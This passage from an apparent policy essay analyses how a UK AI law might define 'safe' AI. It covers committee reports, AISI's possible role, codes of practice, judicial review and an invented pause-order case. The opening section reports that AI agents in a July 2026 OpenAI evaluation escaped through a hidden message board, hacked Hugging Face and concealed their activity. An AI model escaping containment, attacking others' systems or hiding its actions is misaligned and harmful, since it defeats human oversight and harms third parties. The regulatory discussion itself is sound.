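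### The July 2026 escape

That second kind of risk became much less hypothetical in July 2026. During an internal evaluation at OpenAI, several AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) got past the limits of the test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They reached the internet, hacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face and tried to conceal their activity.

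Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, on 4 September. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, how confident the Government was in developers' tests, and whether voluntary commitments, including those companies made at Seoul in 2024, were still sufficient.

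California's SB 53 did not cover the incident, but a law that treated loss of control as a harm in itself would require the developer to report an escape even if it caused no damage. This broader definition seems better for reporting, because regulators learn a lot from near misses. But it would be a harsh basis for punishment, because a company that runs demanding tests will find more escapes than one that barely tests.

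The Government responded by announcing an "agentic AI incident response capability" to help deal with attacks once they had started. It did not revive earlier plans for a law to prevent them. The Guardian reported on 18 September that proposals for compulsory testing before release, made while Keir Starmer was Prime Minister, had lapsed under his successor, Andy Burnham.

Some parliamentarians wanted to go much further than testing. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support the Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI with greater intellectual capacity than humans. The Government replied that this was not the right approach. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a Government struggling to agree how far rules should go and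 which risks they should address.

Narayan tried to sound firmer on 12 October. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and compared the moment to 1833, when Britain created its factory inspectorate. He said earlier laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The inspectorate began with only four inspectors for thousands of mills, whereas AISI has over a hundred technical experts.

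The comparison also weakens his argument. The Factory Act 1833 gave the four inspectors a legal right to enter the mills, whereas AISI's experts can examine a model before release only if its developer agrees.

### A definition based on human rights

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses. After taking evidence for a year, the committee published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September. The report concentrates on equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy. Most of its examples are of deployed systems. They include software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, tools that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and facial recognition in public places without consent.

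The committee wants an AI bill that sorts systems by risk. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) describes a scheme with several levels:

- The law would ban some uses outright because they are incompatible with human rights. Subliminal techniques and inappropriate profiling are possible examples, and the public would be consulted on the details.
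- Other systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone used them.
- Low-risk systems would face fewer and lighter duties.

A new independent body would oversee all this, write codes of practice and punish companies that broke the rules. Everyone in the supply chain would have to take the care needed to prevent "an unacceptable risk to human rights". Those who had more control or created more serious risks would have heavier duties.

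If Parliament bans a practice outright, as the EU did with most emotion recognition at work, nobody has to calculate an acceptable failure rate. The middle level is harder. Suppose a prison wants software that predicts violence, and tests show that it wrongly labels 6% of Black prisoners and 4% of white prisoners as dangerous. A regulator asked to approve the software could not rely on the word "unacceptable" to decide whether the gap was acceptable, whether to compare it with the prison officers' own record, or whether greater accuracy could justify a larger gap.

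The regulator, which would have no product to sell, would at least have to answer them before the prison used the software. Under the EU's scheme, the supplier usually makes that first judgement about its own system.

The committee also objects to large developers passing liability to the organisations that use their systems. In the prison example, the supplier chose the training data and knows how the software works, while the governor may know only what was in the brochure. A duty on the governor alone would fall on the person less able to find problems with the software. But the supplier can't see everything either. If officers start to treat a "medium" score as proof that a prisoner is violent, the fault lies in how the prison uses the tool. The committee's graded duties could cover both failures, provided the bill stated clearly who had to check what.

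### The Business Committee's ten gaps

A month after the human rights report, Liam Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began a longer inquiry into frontier AI. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained on 13 October why safety concerns had led them to leave. MPs then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before hearing from AISI and government officials.

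The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on 18 November. It lists ten gaps in the British framework, starting with the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee says decisions about which risks society should accept, and which safeguards should manage them, "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Research and academic institutions would inform those decisions.

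It makes sense to put the definitions first, because several of the other gaps are hard to close without them. The committee wants developers to produce evidence of safety before release, independent experts to verify it, and someone to have the power to restrict or halt a model. An expert can't verify that a model is safe enough until someone has decided how safe it must be. Officials with the power to halt models would face constant legal challenges if they had to invent the limit each time they used it.

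Parliament could close other gaps before agreeing on an acceptable yearly chance of a catastrophe. It could give AISI or a regulator access to unreleased models, protect whistleblowers and require developers to report escapes. These measures would also produce some of the evidence needed to set that limit, so it would be a mistake to delay them until the limit is set.

The remaining gaps concern how developers train, contain and use models internally, the release of models that nobody can recall, and compensation for people whom AI harms. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy the model, so if a regulator sets the limit wrongly and discovers a danger afterwards, it can't undo the mistake by recalling every copy.

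The two committees overlap more than their titles suggest, but they begin from different harms.

| | Joint Committee on Human Rights | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main harms | Discrimination, loss of privacy, lack of a remedy | Misuse, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Main targets | The whole supply chain, including deployers | Chiefly developers of frontier models |
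| Who decides what is acceptable | Legislation bans some uses; an independent body oversees the rest | Government, accountable to Parliament |
| Check before use or release | Approval for high-risk systems | Safety evidence that independent experts can verify |
| General duty | Take due care to prevent unacceptable risks to rights | Prevent harm |

The Business Committee's proposed duty to prevent harm would need limits, because nobody can prevent every harm from a product with millions of users. A court could hardly convict a developer because one user wrote a fraudulent email with its chatbot. British workplace law requires employers to do only what is reasonably practicable, and an AI bill would need a similar phrase or a list of the harms it covers.

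There are good reasons to give ministers the final decision, since they answer to voters and can see secret intelligence. But they also want AI companies to invest in Britain, and Onwurah's letter shows why that might worry people. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken what she described as a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. She called this a clear conflict of interest. Clifford would not set risk thresholds in either job, but ministers' AI advisers often come from a small circle, and many of the experts in it work for the companies that the thresholds would restrict.

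The committee's answer is accountability to Parliament, which would be a real check if MPs saw the proposed threshold, the evidence behind it and the advice that ministers rejected, but a weak one if they could only vote on a finished document. The committee itself could not obtain the full METR report from Anthropic.

### AISI's letter and the four principles

The Government gave part of its answer on 30 November, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the other Commons committees. He read aloud two passages from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which AISI's directors had sent him the day before to warn him about the growing risks. The directors believed, though they were highly uncertain, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".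 They also told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development.

AISI described current safety methods as having "significant limitations" and saw no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If a statutory definition of safe AI allowed the release of any model developed using the best current safety methods, a developer could comply fully and still release one that nobody knew how to control.

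Burnham then proposed four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out as guardrails for an international agreement:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
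4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

These are a better start on a definition than the 2023 principle of safety, security and robustness. Engineers can partly test the ability to step in, for example by ordering an agent to stop mid-task and measuring how often it does. An official can check whether a developer reported an incident on time.

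They still don't settle how much risk is acceptable. An agent that obeys 999 out of 1,000 stop orders might be fine for booking restaurants and intolerable for running a power station. The third principle lets experts check whether developers are managing risks, which is different from checking whether the remaining risk is low enough. A company could diligently halve a risk and still have a model that most people would want to keep off the market.

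The first principle depends on whose wishes count. If an AI agent obeys a fraudster who tells it to empty a pensioner's bank account, it has done what its user wanted. The fourth principle is supposed to cover such cases, but a bill would have to define "good" and "bad actors", and it couldn't simply list the bad actors in advance.

Burnham called the principles the start of a conversation. He wants other countries to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. At home, Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. He asked companies to be transparent but did not announce a law that would require it.

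Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Byrne told the Prime Minister that the principles echoed much of his committee's report, then raised Anthropic's redactions and asked whether the leading companies would accept the principles. Burnham replied that he had been speaking to the companies directly and that even they were becoming worried about the acceleration. He also suggested that the independent experts might work inside the companies' laboratories, an idea the official summary left out.

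The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is going through Parliament, would require providers of essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It also covers data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. The reports would help officials learn about AI-assisted attacks. Burnham said these had become more common, with the National Cyber Security Centre receiving more reports of them in November than in the previous six months combined. But the duty would fall mainly on the organisations attacked, so a developer whose agent escaped without damaging an essential service might have nothing to report.

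### What should AISI become?

Almost everyone in this debate wants AISI to do more, but they disagree about what its role should be. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, wants it to be a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wants it to be an independent technical body. The Business Committee wants it to advise a separate regulator. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes AISI as proceeding carefully while calls for regulation grow.

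Suppose that, five days before a model's release, AISI's experts take only two hours to get around its safeguards against biological weapons. If AISI were a regulator, it could order the company to delay the release. If it were a technical body, it could tell the company and ministers, and perhaps the public, but the company could still release the model. Under the Business Committee's arrangement, AISI would send its findings to a regulator, which would decide whether two hours was too short.

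Making AISI the regulator would be the quickest option and would give the power to the body with the expertise, but it might make the testing worse. Companies currently show AISI unreleased models voluntarily, and their engineers help its staff get the best performance out of the models. Engineers who knew that a bad result could stop a release might answer AISI's questions truthfully but no longer volunteer anything it hadn't asked about.

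British aviation separates these jobs. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why aircraft crash, and the Civil Aviation Authority regulates the airlines. Pilots can talk more freely to investigators who aim to prevent the next accident, not to assign blame. AISI could work similarly, although it tests before an accident, when a company has more to lose by being frank.

Separating the regulator from AISI also has a drawback. Few people can evaluate a frontier model well, and AI companies can pay them far more than the civil service can. If the regulator hired its own evaluators, it would compete with AISI for them. Without them, it might accept AISI's conclusions without understanding them, which would leave AISI making decisions it doesn't have to answer for.

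The Business Committee's option seems the best of the three, as long as the regulator has enough specialists to question AISI's advice. AISI could measure how long the safeguards lasted, and someone with a public mandate could decide how long they must last. AISI would also need a legal right of access to models, because companies would be more cautious about what they shared voluntarily if there were a separate regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

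### What the British public wants

Polls suggest that people in Britain want an outside authority to decide what counts as safe AI. In a January 2025 YouGov survey of 2,344 adults for ControlAI, 87% said they would support a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. Only 9% trusted the chief executives of technology companies to act in the public interest when discussing regulation.

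ControlAI had an obvious interest in the result, and it is hard to object to a company proving that its product is safe. The proposal did not mention what the proof might cost or how long it might delay new models. It also did not define "safe", so some respondents may have imagined a chatbot that never gives wrong medical advice and others a machine that can't take over the world.

In the same poll, three quarters of respondents wanted the law to prohibit developing AI that can escape its environment, and 63% wanted to prohibit AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful. These are rough capability thresholds, and both became practical concerns in the following two years. OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, and AISI's letter concerned AI that builds better AI. Most respondents therefore seemed to have answered questions that ministers still describe as the beginning of a conversation,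 though people may answer differently when a ban would affect a product they use every day.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, surveyed 3,513 UK residents for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). They found that 72% would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations governed it, up from 62% two years earlier, and that 88% considered it important for government or regulators to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public. In the Lords debate of June 2026, a peer quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the Government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes".

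Both surveys are good evidence that people don't want companies to decide alone, but much weaker evidence about which public body should decide. "Government or regulators" covers both a minister who answers to Parliament and an independent agency that doesn't, and the parliamentary committees are mostly arguing about which of those two to choose. A drafter also can't learn from the surveys how serious "serious harm" must be, or how likely.

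### The case against a frontier law

On 6 December, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, opposed a law requiring independent tests of advanced AI models, which was the main request of ControlAI's respondents. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he thought acting alone could restrict Britain's access to technology from overseas. Most frontier development happens in the United States and China. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, adds that Reynolds was especially worried about losing access to the newest models.

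Losing them could be costly. The Business Committee cites OECD estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the British economy over the next decade. Access also matters for safety, because hospitals and government departments need good AI tools to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

However, a developer would also lose money by staying away. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company earns £600 million a year from British customers and releases two new models a year, each of which would add £120 million a year to those earnings. If a compulsory test delayed each British launch by six weeks, the company would lose about £14 million per launch. If each test also cost £10 million, the total would be about £48 million a year, far less than the £600 million it would give up by leaving. A late launch therefore seems more likely than a permanent withdrawal, unless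 the company fears that its secrets will leak or that bigger countries will copy the rule.

Experience in the EU suggests the same. Questions from the Irish data protection regulator delayed the launch of Google's Bard chatbot there until July 2023, almost four months after its launch in Britain. But AI advances quickly, and a delay of that length could hurt a British company whose American rival already had the new model.

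The alternative is to regulate AI at the point of use, which successive governments have preferred for most systems. A hospital regulator can require evidence about a triage tool wherever its developer is based, because the hospital is in Britain. This approach also works better for downloadable models, because British law can stop a British bank from using a Chinese company's model to assess loans, even though it can't stop the company from publishing the weights. Narayan made a similar point in October, when he said that openly distributed models make it impossible for a country to be an isolated island.

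Point-of-use regulation is much weaker against harms that occur without any approved use. A criminal who downloads a model to attack hospitals will not seek approval. OpenAI's agents escaped during a company's own test, before there was a product or a customer, so British pre-release tests would not have prevented the escape either. To prevent such incidents, a law would have to cover how developers train and contain their models, which is where Britain's limited reach over foreign companies matters most.

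Parliament could regulate at least some frontier research directly, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. It could protect DeepMind's British staff if they reported a danger, and require the company to report escapes from tests it ran in Britain. DeepMind's American parent might move sensitive work abroad to avoid stricter rules, which is a good reason to seek the international agreement Burnham wants. He hopes to negotiate it in 2027. If British law already required reporting and independent checks by then, Britain would be in a stronger position to ask other countries to require them too.

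## How a definition in a UK AI bill would bind regulators, developers and courts

A UK AI Act would consist mainly of duties, powers and offences, and its definition of "safe" would have legal force only where one of them used it. The Act could use the definition to require a regulator to investigate and to give a developer a defence, but a judge might still have to decide what the definition meant.

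### What a regulator must do, may do and must consider

If a regulator "must" assess every new frontier model under the bill and skips one, someone affected can ask a court to order the assessment. If it "may" assess them, it can usually choose not to, provided its reasons are lawful.

Parliament often requires a regulator or minister to "have regard to" something, which means they must consider it properly but can give it whatever weight they reasonably think it deserves. For example, when ministers change the rules on medical devices under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021, safeguarding public health must be their overarching objective. They must also have regard to the safety and availability of devices, and to whether people are likely to see Britain as a good place to develop them. An AI bill that listed safety and investment without ranking them would let a regulator put investment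 first.

"Have regard" clauses can still have some effect. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken its duty to have due regard to equality when it used facial recognition in public. The police had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, and the manufacturer had refused for commercial reasons to disclose its training data. The judges did not find that the software was biased, or say how much bias would have been acceptable. Such a clause can make a public body look for evidence, but somebody else has to decide what is acceptable.

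### How far ministers can change a definition

Parliament can let ministers define a term by secondary legislation, but the definition has to stay within the meaning of the Act. The police can restrict protests that may cause "serious disruption to the life of the community", and ministers have a power to clarify that phrase. In 2023 the Home Secretary used this power to make regulations defining serious disruption as anything "more than minor". Both Houses approved the regulations, but the campaign group Liberty challenged them, and the High Court and then the Court of Appeal held them unlawful because "serious" cannot mean "more than minor". If an AI Act protected the public from "serious harm", a minister probably could not define serious harm as starting at 10,000 deaths.

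Parliament controls such regulations in two main ways. Under the draft affirmative procedure, ministers can't make them until both Houses have approved a draft. Under the negative procedure, they normally take effect unless either House objects within 40 days. Members can't amend the text under either procedure, and a government with a majority rarely loses. After 1979, the Commons went more than forty years without annulling an instrument under the negative procedure.

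The Government used both procedures in the Crime and Policing Bill, and its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) explains why. It chose the affirmative procedure for its power to extend the Online Safety Act to more AI services because the regulations would determine which services the law covered, what their providers had to do and what powers the regulator had. It kept the negative procedure for a narrower power to list the kinds of online service that must preserve a dead child's data because the main duties were already in an Act.

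The same division would suit an AI bill. Both Houses should have to approve a change to the list of harms or the acceptable level of risk, while the negative procedure would be enough for changes to the format of an incident report.

The list of services can also refer to outside research as it changes (lawyers call this an "ambulatory reference"), so ministers don't have to make new regulations every time children move to a different app. An AI law could likewise keep its test methods up to date by referring to a technical standard "as amended from time to time". But if the standard also contained the acceptable failure rate, a private committee could change the law without a vote in Parliament.

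The AI power is a "Henry VIII" clause, which lets ministers amend an Act of Parliament. Critics said such clauses weaken democratic scrutiny, according to Computing's *Government seeks sweeping powers to tackle online harms*. One critic in Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* said the problem was the use of such wide powers. The Government replied that it had not finished consulting and did not want to wait for another suitable bill. It also pointed out that ministers could use the power only to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services in certain serious crimes.

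Speed is a good reason to let ministers add a new type of chatbot to an existing scheme, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much catastrophic risk the public should bear. That decision deserves a debate in which members of Parliament can propose a different number.

### Two kinds of code

Developers would probably consult a code of practice more often than the Act itself. British law has two well-known models for the legal effect of a code, one for workplaces and one for social media.

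Under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the Health and Safety Executive can approve a code of practice, whether its own or someone else's, after consulting and with a minister's consent. Suppose a similar code for AI recommended 40 hours of expert attacks on a model's safeguards, and a developer stopped after ten. Departing from the code would not in itself be an offence. But if the developer were prosecuted for inadequate testing and the prosecutor proved the shortfall, a rule like section 17 of the Act would require the court to treat the testing as inadequate, unless the developer satisfied the court that it had met its duty in some other way.

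The *Online Safety Act 2023*, which regulates social media and search engines, takes the opposite approach. Under section 49, a company that uses the measures in the code issued by Ofcom, the communications regulator, is treated as having complied with the matching duty. A company can choose other measures, but it then loses this safe harbour, and Ofcom has to judge whether those measures are good enough.

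| | Workplace code (section 17) | Online safety code (section 49) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who approves it | HSE, with a minister's consent | Ofcom, after a minister lays it before Parliament; either House can block it |
| If a company follows it | The Act does not guarantee that this is enough | The company has complied |
| If a company departs from it | In a prosecution, the company must show that it met the duty another way | Ofcom assesses the alternative; any court must consider relevant parts of the code |
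| Likely effect on developers | They keep evidence for every departure | They do what the code lists |

In practice the two are closer than they look in the table. HSE states in its codes that following them is enough to comply with the law on the matters they cover, and most companies treat that assurance as a safe harbour. But the 1974 Act does not oblige a court to accept it.

A safe harbour is attractive to a small company that can't afford lawyers, but it can also discourage developers from doing more or better testing than the code requires. Suppose an AI code on Ofcom's model required 40 hours of attacks, and a developer completed them without finding a problem. Stopping there would give it the same legal protection as continuing, while another hour might reveal a serious weakness and force it to decide whether to delay the release. If someone invented a better test the following month,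 using it would add little legal protection until Ofcom changed the code.

To change the code, Ofcom has to consult widely, then send the draft to a minister, who lays it before Parliament for 40 days. The code comes into force 21 days after Ofcom issues it. The process therefore takes at least 61 days after the consultation ends, and long parliamentary recesses don't count towards the 40. Ofcom can skip most of these steps for minor amendments, but a new way of testing whether a model can hide its abilities would be unlikely to count as minor.

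A minister can also order changes to most Ofcom codes before they reach Parliament, but only for exceptional reasons of national security, public safety, public health or foreign relations, and can't require a particular measure. The minister normally has to publish the reasons, and both Houses then have to approve the revised code. An AI bill would need similar limits, because the minister responsible for AI safety may also be trying to persuade the developers to build data centres in Britain.

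Many duties in the Online Safety Act begin only when the first code on them comes into force, which is another feature an AI Act should avoid. The first draft code for the extra duties on the largest social media services appeared in Ofcom's *Consultation* (2026) in July 2026, nearly three years after the Act passed. A late code therefore postpones the law, as late standards did in the EU. An AI Act could instead start its general duty on a fixed date and let developers justify their own methods until a code was ready.

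For frontier models, the workplace version seems better because it gives developers a reason to follow the code without letting them assume that compliance is enough. A safe harbour is more suitable for a narrow tool whose tests change slowly. If Parliament wanted a safe harbour for frontier models, it could withdraw the protection from any developer that knew of a danger the code had missed. The Supreme Court took a similar approach to the two companies that knew more about noise than the official code covered.

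### When a hospital departs from a code

Codes also bind public bodies that use AI, though less strictly than a statute would. The leading case is *R (Munjaz) v Mersey Care NHS Trust* (2005). Colonel Munjaz was a patient at Ashworth, a high-security psychiatric hospital. A government code recommended that a doctor review a secluded patient every four hours, but Ashworth's policy made reviews much less frequent as seclusion went on.

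The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the hospital by three to two. Lord Bingham held that the code was guidance, not an instruction, but that a hospital should depart from it only for "cogent reasons". Ashworth had such reasons because the code was for psychiatric hospitals in general, and Ashworth held unusually dangerous patients, some of whom needed seclusion for much longer.

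Suppose an AI code advised hospitals to have a nurse check every rating from a triage tool. A hospital could lawfully check only one rating in five if it had good evidence that this was as safe for its own patients. A shortage of nurses alone would not be a lawful reason to check fewer.

### Standards that a minister designates

Technical standards rank below the code. A minister can "designate" a standard for products sold in Great Britain by publishing a reference to it on the Government's website. Following a designated standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer that does so gets the same kind of rebuttable presumption of conformity as it would from following a harmonised standard in the EU.

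Most designated standards began in European or international standards bodies, and the British Standards Institution helps write them. The minister can choose to designate only part of a standard, attach a restriction or withdraw the designation. These powers would be useful for AI because a minister could, for example, accept a European method for measuring a recruitment tool's error rate without endorsing the European pass mark.

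Designating a standard has no effect unless the law contains a requirement for the standard to match. No British Act requires AI developers to have a quality management system, so if Britain designated the EU's new standard on AI quality management, it would have little effect until Parliament enacted such a requirement.

### What judges do with a definition

British courts decide for themselves what a statute means. They start with the words, read them in context and consider what Parliament was trying to achieve. A definition can therefore cover technology that did not exist when Parliament wrote it. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". Scientists then learned to create embryos by cloning, without fertilisation. The High Court ruled in 2001 that the Act did not cover these embryos, and Parliament quickly banned human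 reproductive cloning. In 2003 the House of Lords held that the Act did cover them, because Parliament had meant to regulate live human embryos outside the body and had known of only one way to make them.

Judges can't always fill gaps in a law's definitions. The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot that searches the live internet, because it counts as a search service. It does not cover one that answers only from its own model and has no way for users to share content, as ministers explained in the *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026). Both chatbots could give a teenager the same illegal advice. An AI bill that defined its subject by harm, rather than by how a product works, would leave fewer such gaps.

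Numerical definitions still need interpretation. Mr Justice Johnson considered one in *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). Ministers had made regulations to identify "Category 1" services, which have the heaviest duties under the Online Safety Act. A service qualifies if it uses a "content recommender system" and has more than 34 million monthly users in the UK. If its users can also forward or share content, the threshold falls to 7 million.

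The rule targeted services where posts go viral. Wikipedia has about 26 million British users, but most of them read only what they look up. It also has a feed that helps its volunteer moderators find new pages to check, and the regulations defined a recommender system so broadly that the definition might cover this feed. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, feared that it would have to let users filter out unverified editors, which is hard to do when hundreds of people may have written one article.

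Officials had foreseen the problem and considered exempting charities, or counting only recommender systems that were integral to a service, but they worried about creating loopholes. A minister wrote that she "reluctantly" agreed to the thresholds because the Act left the Government little choice.

Wikimedia lost its case. A rule can cover some harmless services and miss some dangerous ones without being irrational, and Mr Justice Johnson noted that nobody had offered a worked-out alternative that was better. The Act also required the minister to take into account how user numbers and features affect the spread of content. The minister had done so in general terms and did not have to study every feature of every website.

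A developer that challenged a limit of 10²⁶ training operations would face the same difficulty. It could lose even if it showed that its model was harmless and a smaller one was dangerous. The judge accepted that strict numerical rules are more common when officials make a very large number of decisions, whereas fewer than 20 services were likely to be in Category 1. But Parliament had chosen thresholds, so the minister had to set them.

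Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, a company's turnover must exceed a threshold before the Competition and Markets Authority can give it special duties, but the authority must also investigate the company and justify its decision. Parliament could use a computing threshold in the same way for AI, since there are few frontier developers.

The Government won, but the court also held that Ofcom had no discretion over what the regulations meant, because that was a question of law for the courts. If the regulations stopped Wikipedia operating, ministers might have to change them or exempt it to protect freedom of expression. In July 2026 Ofcom decided that Wikipedia was not in Category 1. It remains on a list of services to watch, according to MLex's *Wikipedia renews calls for UK online safety rethink despite categorization reprieve* (2026), and the foundation still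 regards a future change as an existential threat. The law firm Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* explains that the case had already delayed the whole register of services, which was due in summer 2025.

### Review or appeal

Wikimedia's case was a judicial review, so the judge asked whether the minister had stayed within his powers, followed a fair process, considered what the law required him to and reasoned rationally. He did not ask whether 7 million was the best number. In an appeal on the merits, a tribunal can hear the evidence again and replace the regulator's decision with its own.

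The word "appeal" in a statute doesn't determine which of these applies. According to Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026), a company on the register has one month to appeal to the Upper Tribunal, and its extra duties are suspended until the case ends. But the Online Safety Act requires the tribunal to apply the principles of judicial review.

Workplace law gives companies more scope to use new evidence on appeal, but less scope to delay a ban. In 2013 inspectors banned the use of some corroded stairways on a Chevron oil installation in the North Sea. Chevron later had the metal tested, and it was strong enough. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that a tribunal could consider those results, even though the inspectors could not have known them. Such a ban stays in force during an appeal unless the tribunal agrees to suspend it.

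An AI law should copy both rules, so that a developer can clear its model with new tests but cannot end a safety pause just by filing a form.

### Criminal offences have to be clearer

Vagueness does the most damage in criminal law. In *R v Rimmington* (2005), prosecutors charged two men with causing a public nuisance. One had sent hundreds of racist letters and packages to individuals. The other, Mr Goldstein, had posted some salt to a friend as a joke, and it leaked in a sorting office, where staff feared it was anthrax.

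The House of Lords ruled for both defendants. Lord Bingham held that people must be able to know what conduct is forbidden before they engage in it. The offence was clear enough if it kept its old meaning, an injury to the community as a whole, but courts could not extend it to separate letters to individuals. Goldstein neither knew nor had reason to know that the salt would escape.

A criminal offence doesn't have to be defined with absolute certainty. The general duties in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* are about as open-ended as criminal law gets, but courts can apply them because employers have decades of cases, codes and accepted practice to learn from. Developers would have no such guidance on an offence of "releasing an unsafe AI model". A British court can't strike down an Act of Parliament, but it would probably read the offence narrowly and give the developer the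 benefit of any real doubt. It would be safer to punish conduct that a developer can easily recognise, such as defying a pause order, hiding a test result or failing to report a model's escape.

The general duties in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 don't in themselves give an injured person a right to sue for compensation, and claimants usually rely on negligence instead. An AI Act should state whether victims can sue for a breach, or courts may spend years working out what Parliament intended.

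### An illustration: an updated model meets the law

Suppose that Parliament has passed an AI Act with four layers. Everything about the scheme below is invented.

| Layer | Contents | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act | A list of harms, including mass casualties and attacks by an AI system that nobody authorised; a duty to reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable; a power to pause releases | Parliament |
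| Regulations | A review for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and for any update that improves its hacking score by a fifth; a limit of one unauthorised attack per 1,000 test tasks; a yearly review of the limit | Minister, with the approval of both Houses |
| Code | A safety case, with tests of the version to be released and 95% confidence that it meets the limit | Regulator, after consultation |
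| Standards | How to isolate the test, count an attack and keep the tasks independent | Standards committee, subject to the regulator's approval |

A developer updates a general-purpose model that is already on sale. Its hacking score rises by 30%, which triggers a review. The developer submits 3,000 tests without a single unauthorised attack. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of unauthorised attacks is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which equals the limit.

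The regulator then discovers that 2,400 of the tests used the old version and only 600 used the update. The bound is therefore 3/600, or 0.5%, which is five times the limit. The regulator orders a six-week pause, but the old version stays on sale.

To justify the pause, the regulator has to prove that the update triggered a review and that the evidence falls short of the code, but not that the model will attack anyone. If the developer believes that the old tests still count because the update hardly changed the model's behaviour, the burden of proof is on the developer, as it would be on a company that departed from a workplace code.

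The developer appeals, with four arguments.

| Developer's argument | Who has the final say | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The update did not trigger a review | The courts, because this depends on what the regulations mean | Fails: 30% is more than a fifth |
| The old tests should count | The tribunal in a merits appeal; in a judicial review, the regulator if its view was rational | Depends on the evidence |
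| One in 1,000 is too strict | The minister and Parliament, unless the limit is unlawful | Fails, as Wikimedia's challenge did |
| The regulator gave the developer no chance to respond | The tribunal | Could overturn the pause even if the tests were inadequate |

The second argument is the difficult one. In a judicial review, the tribunal would probably let the regulator's view stand, since a rational expert could hold it. In a merits appeal, it would have to hear the engineers and decide for itself. It would need members who could follow the evidence, or it might believe the more fluent witness. The developer could also run another 2,400 tests on the update during the pause. If all were clean, it would have 3,000 clean tests on the right version, and the dispute could end without a ruling.

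The appeal has to be quick. Wikimedia's case was expedited, but judgment still came five and a half months after ministers made the regulations. A six-week pause would have ended long before the judgment, and the developer would have been unable to recover lost sales. If the appeal had suspended the pause, the public would have had no protection during those months. Giving the tribunal a fixed deadline of, say, 21 days would be fairer to both the developer and the public.

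The regulator also needs to obtain the evidence. Courts may reject developers' claims that its requests are excessive. Meta, X and TikTok failed to show that Ofcom's demands for data on content moderation were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*.

Suppose instead that the Act had only required models to be "safe" and let the regulator stop "unsafe" ones. The developer could argue that an attack that damages nothing is not a harm, that its rivals' models are worse, or that 0.5% is safe enough. None of these arguments is absurd, so the tribunal would have to decide which harms count, what to compare the model with and how much risk to allow. It would do so in one case about one product, after hearing from the two sides but not the public. If the regulator set a limit in its code, the developer could object that Parliament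 had never given the regulator the power to decide how much risk the country should accept.

The detailed scheme can also go wrong. A limit of one in 1,000 might be far too lenient for a model that performs millions of tasks a day, and the courts would still have to apply it. The yearly review is meant to make the minister reconsider the limit and defend it in public. The old limit should stay in force until the review is complete, because otherwise a minister could abolish it by missing the deadline.

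### When a hospital uses the model

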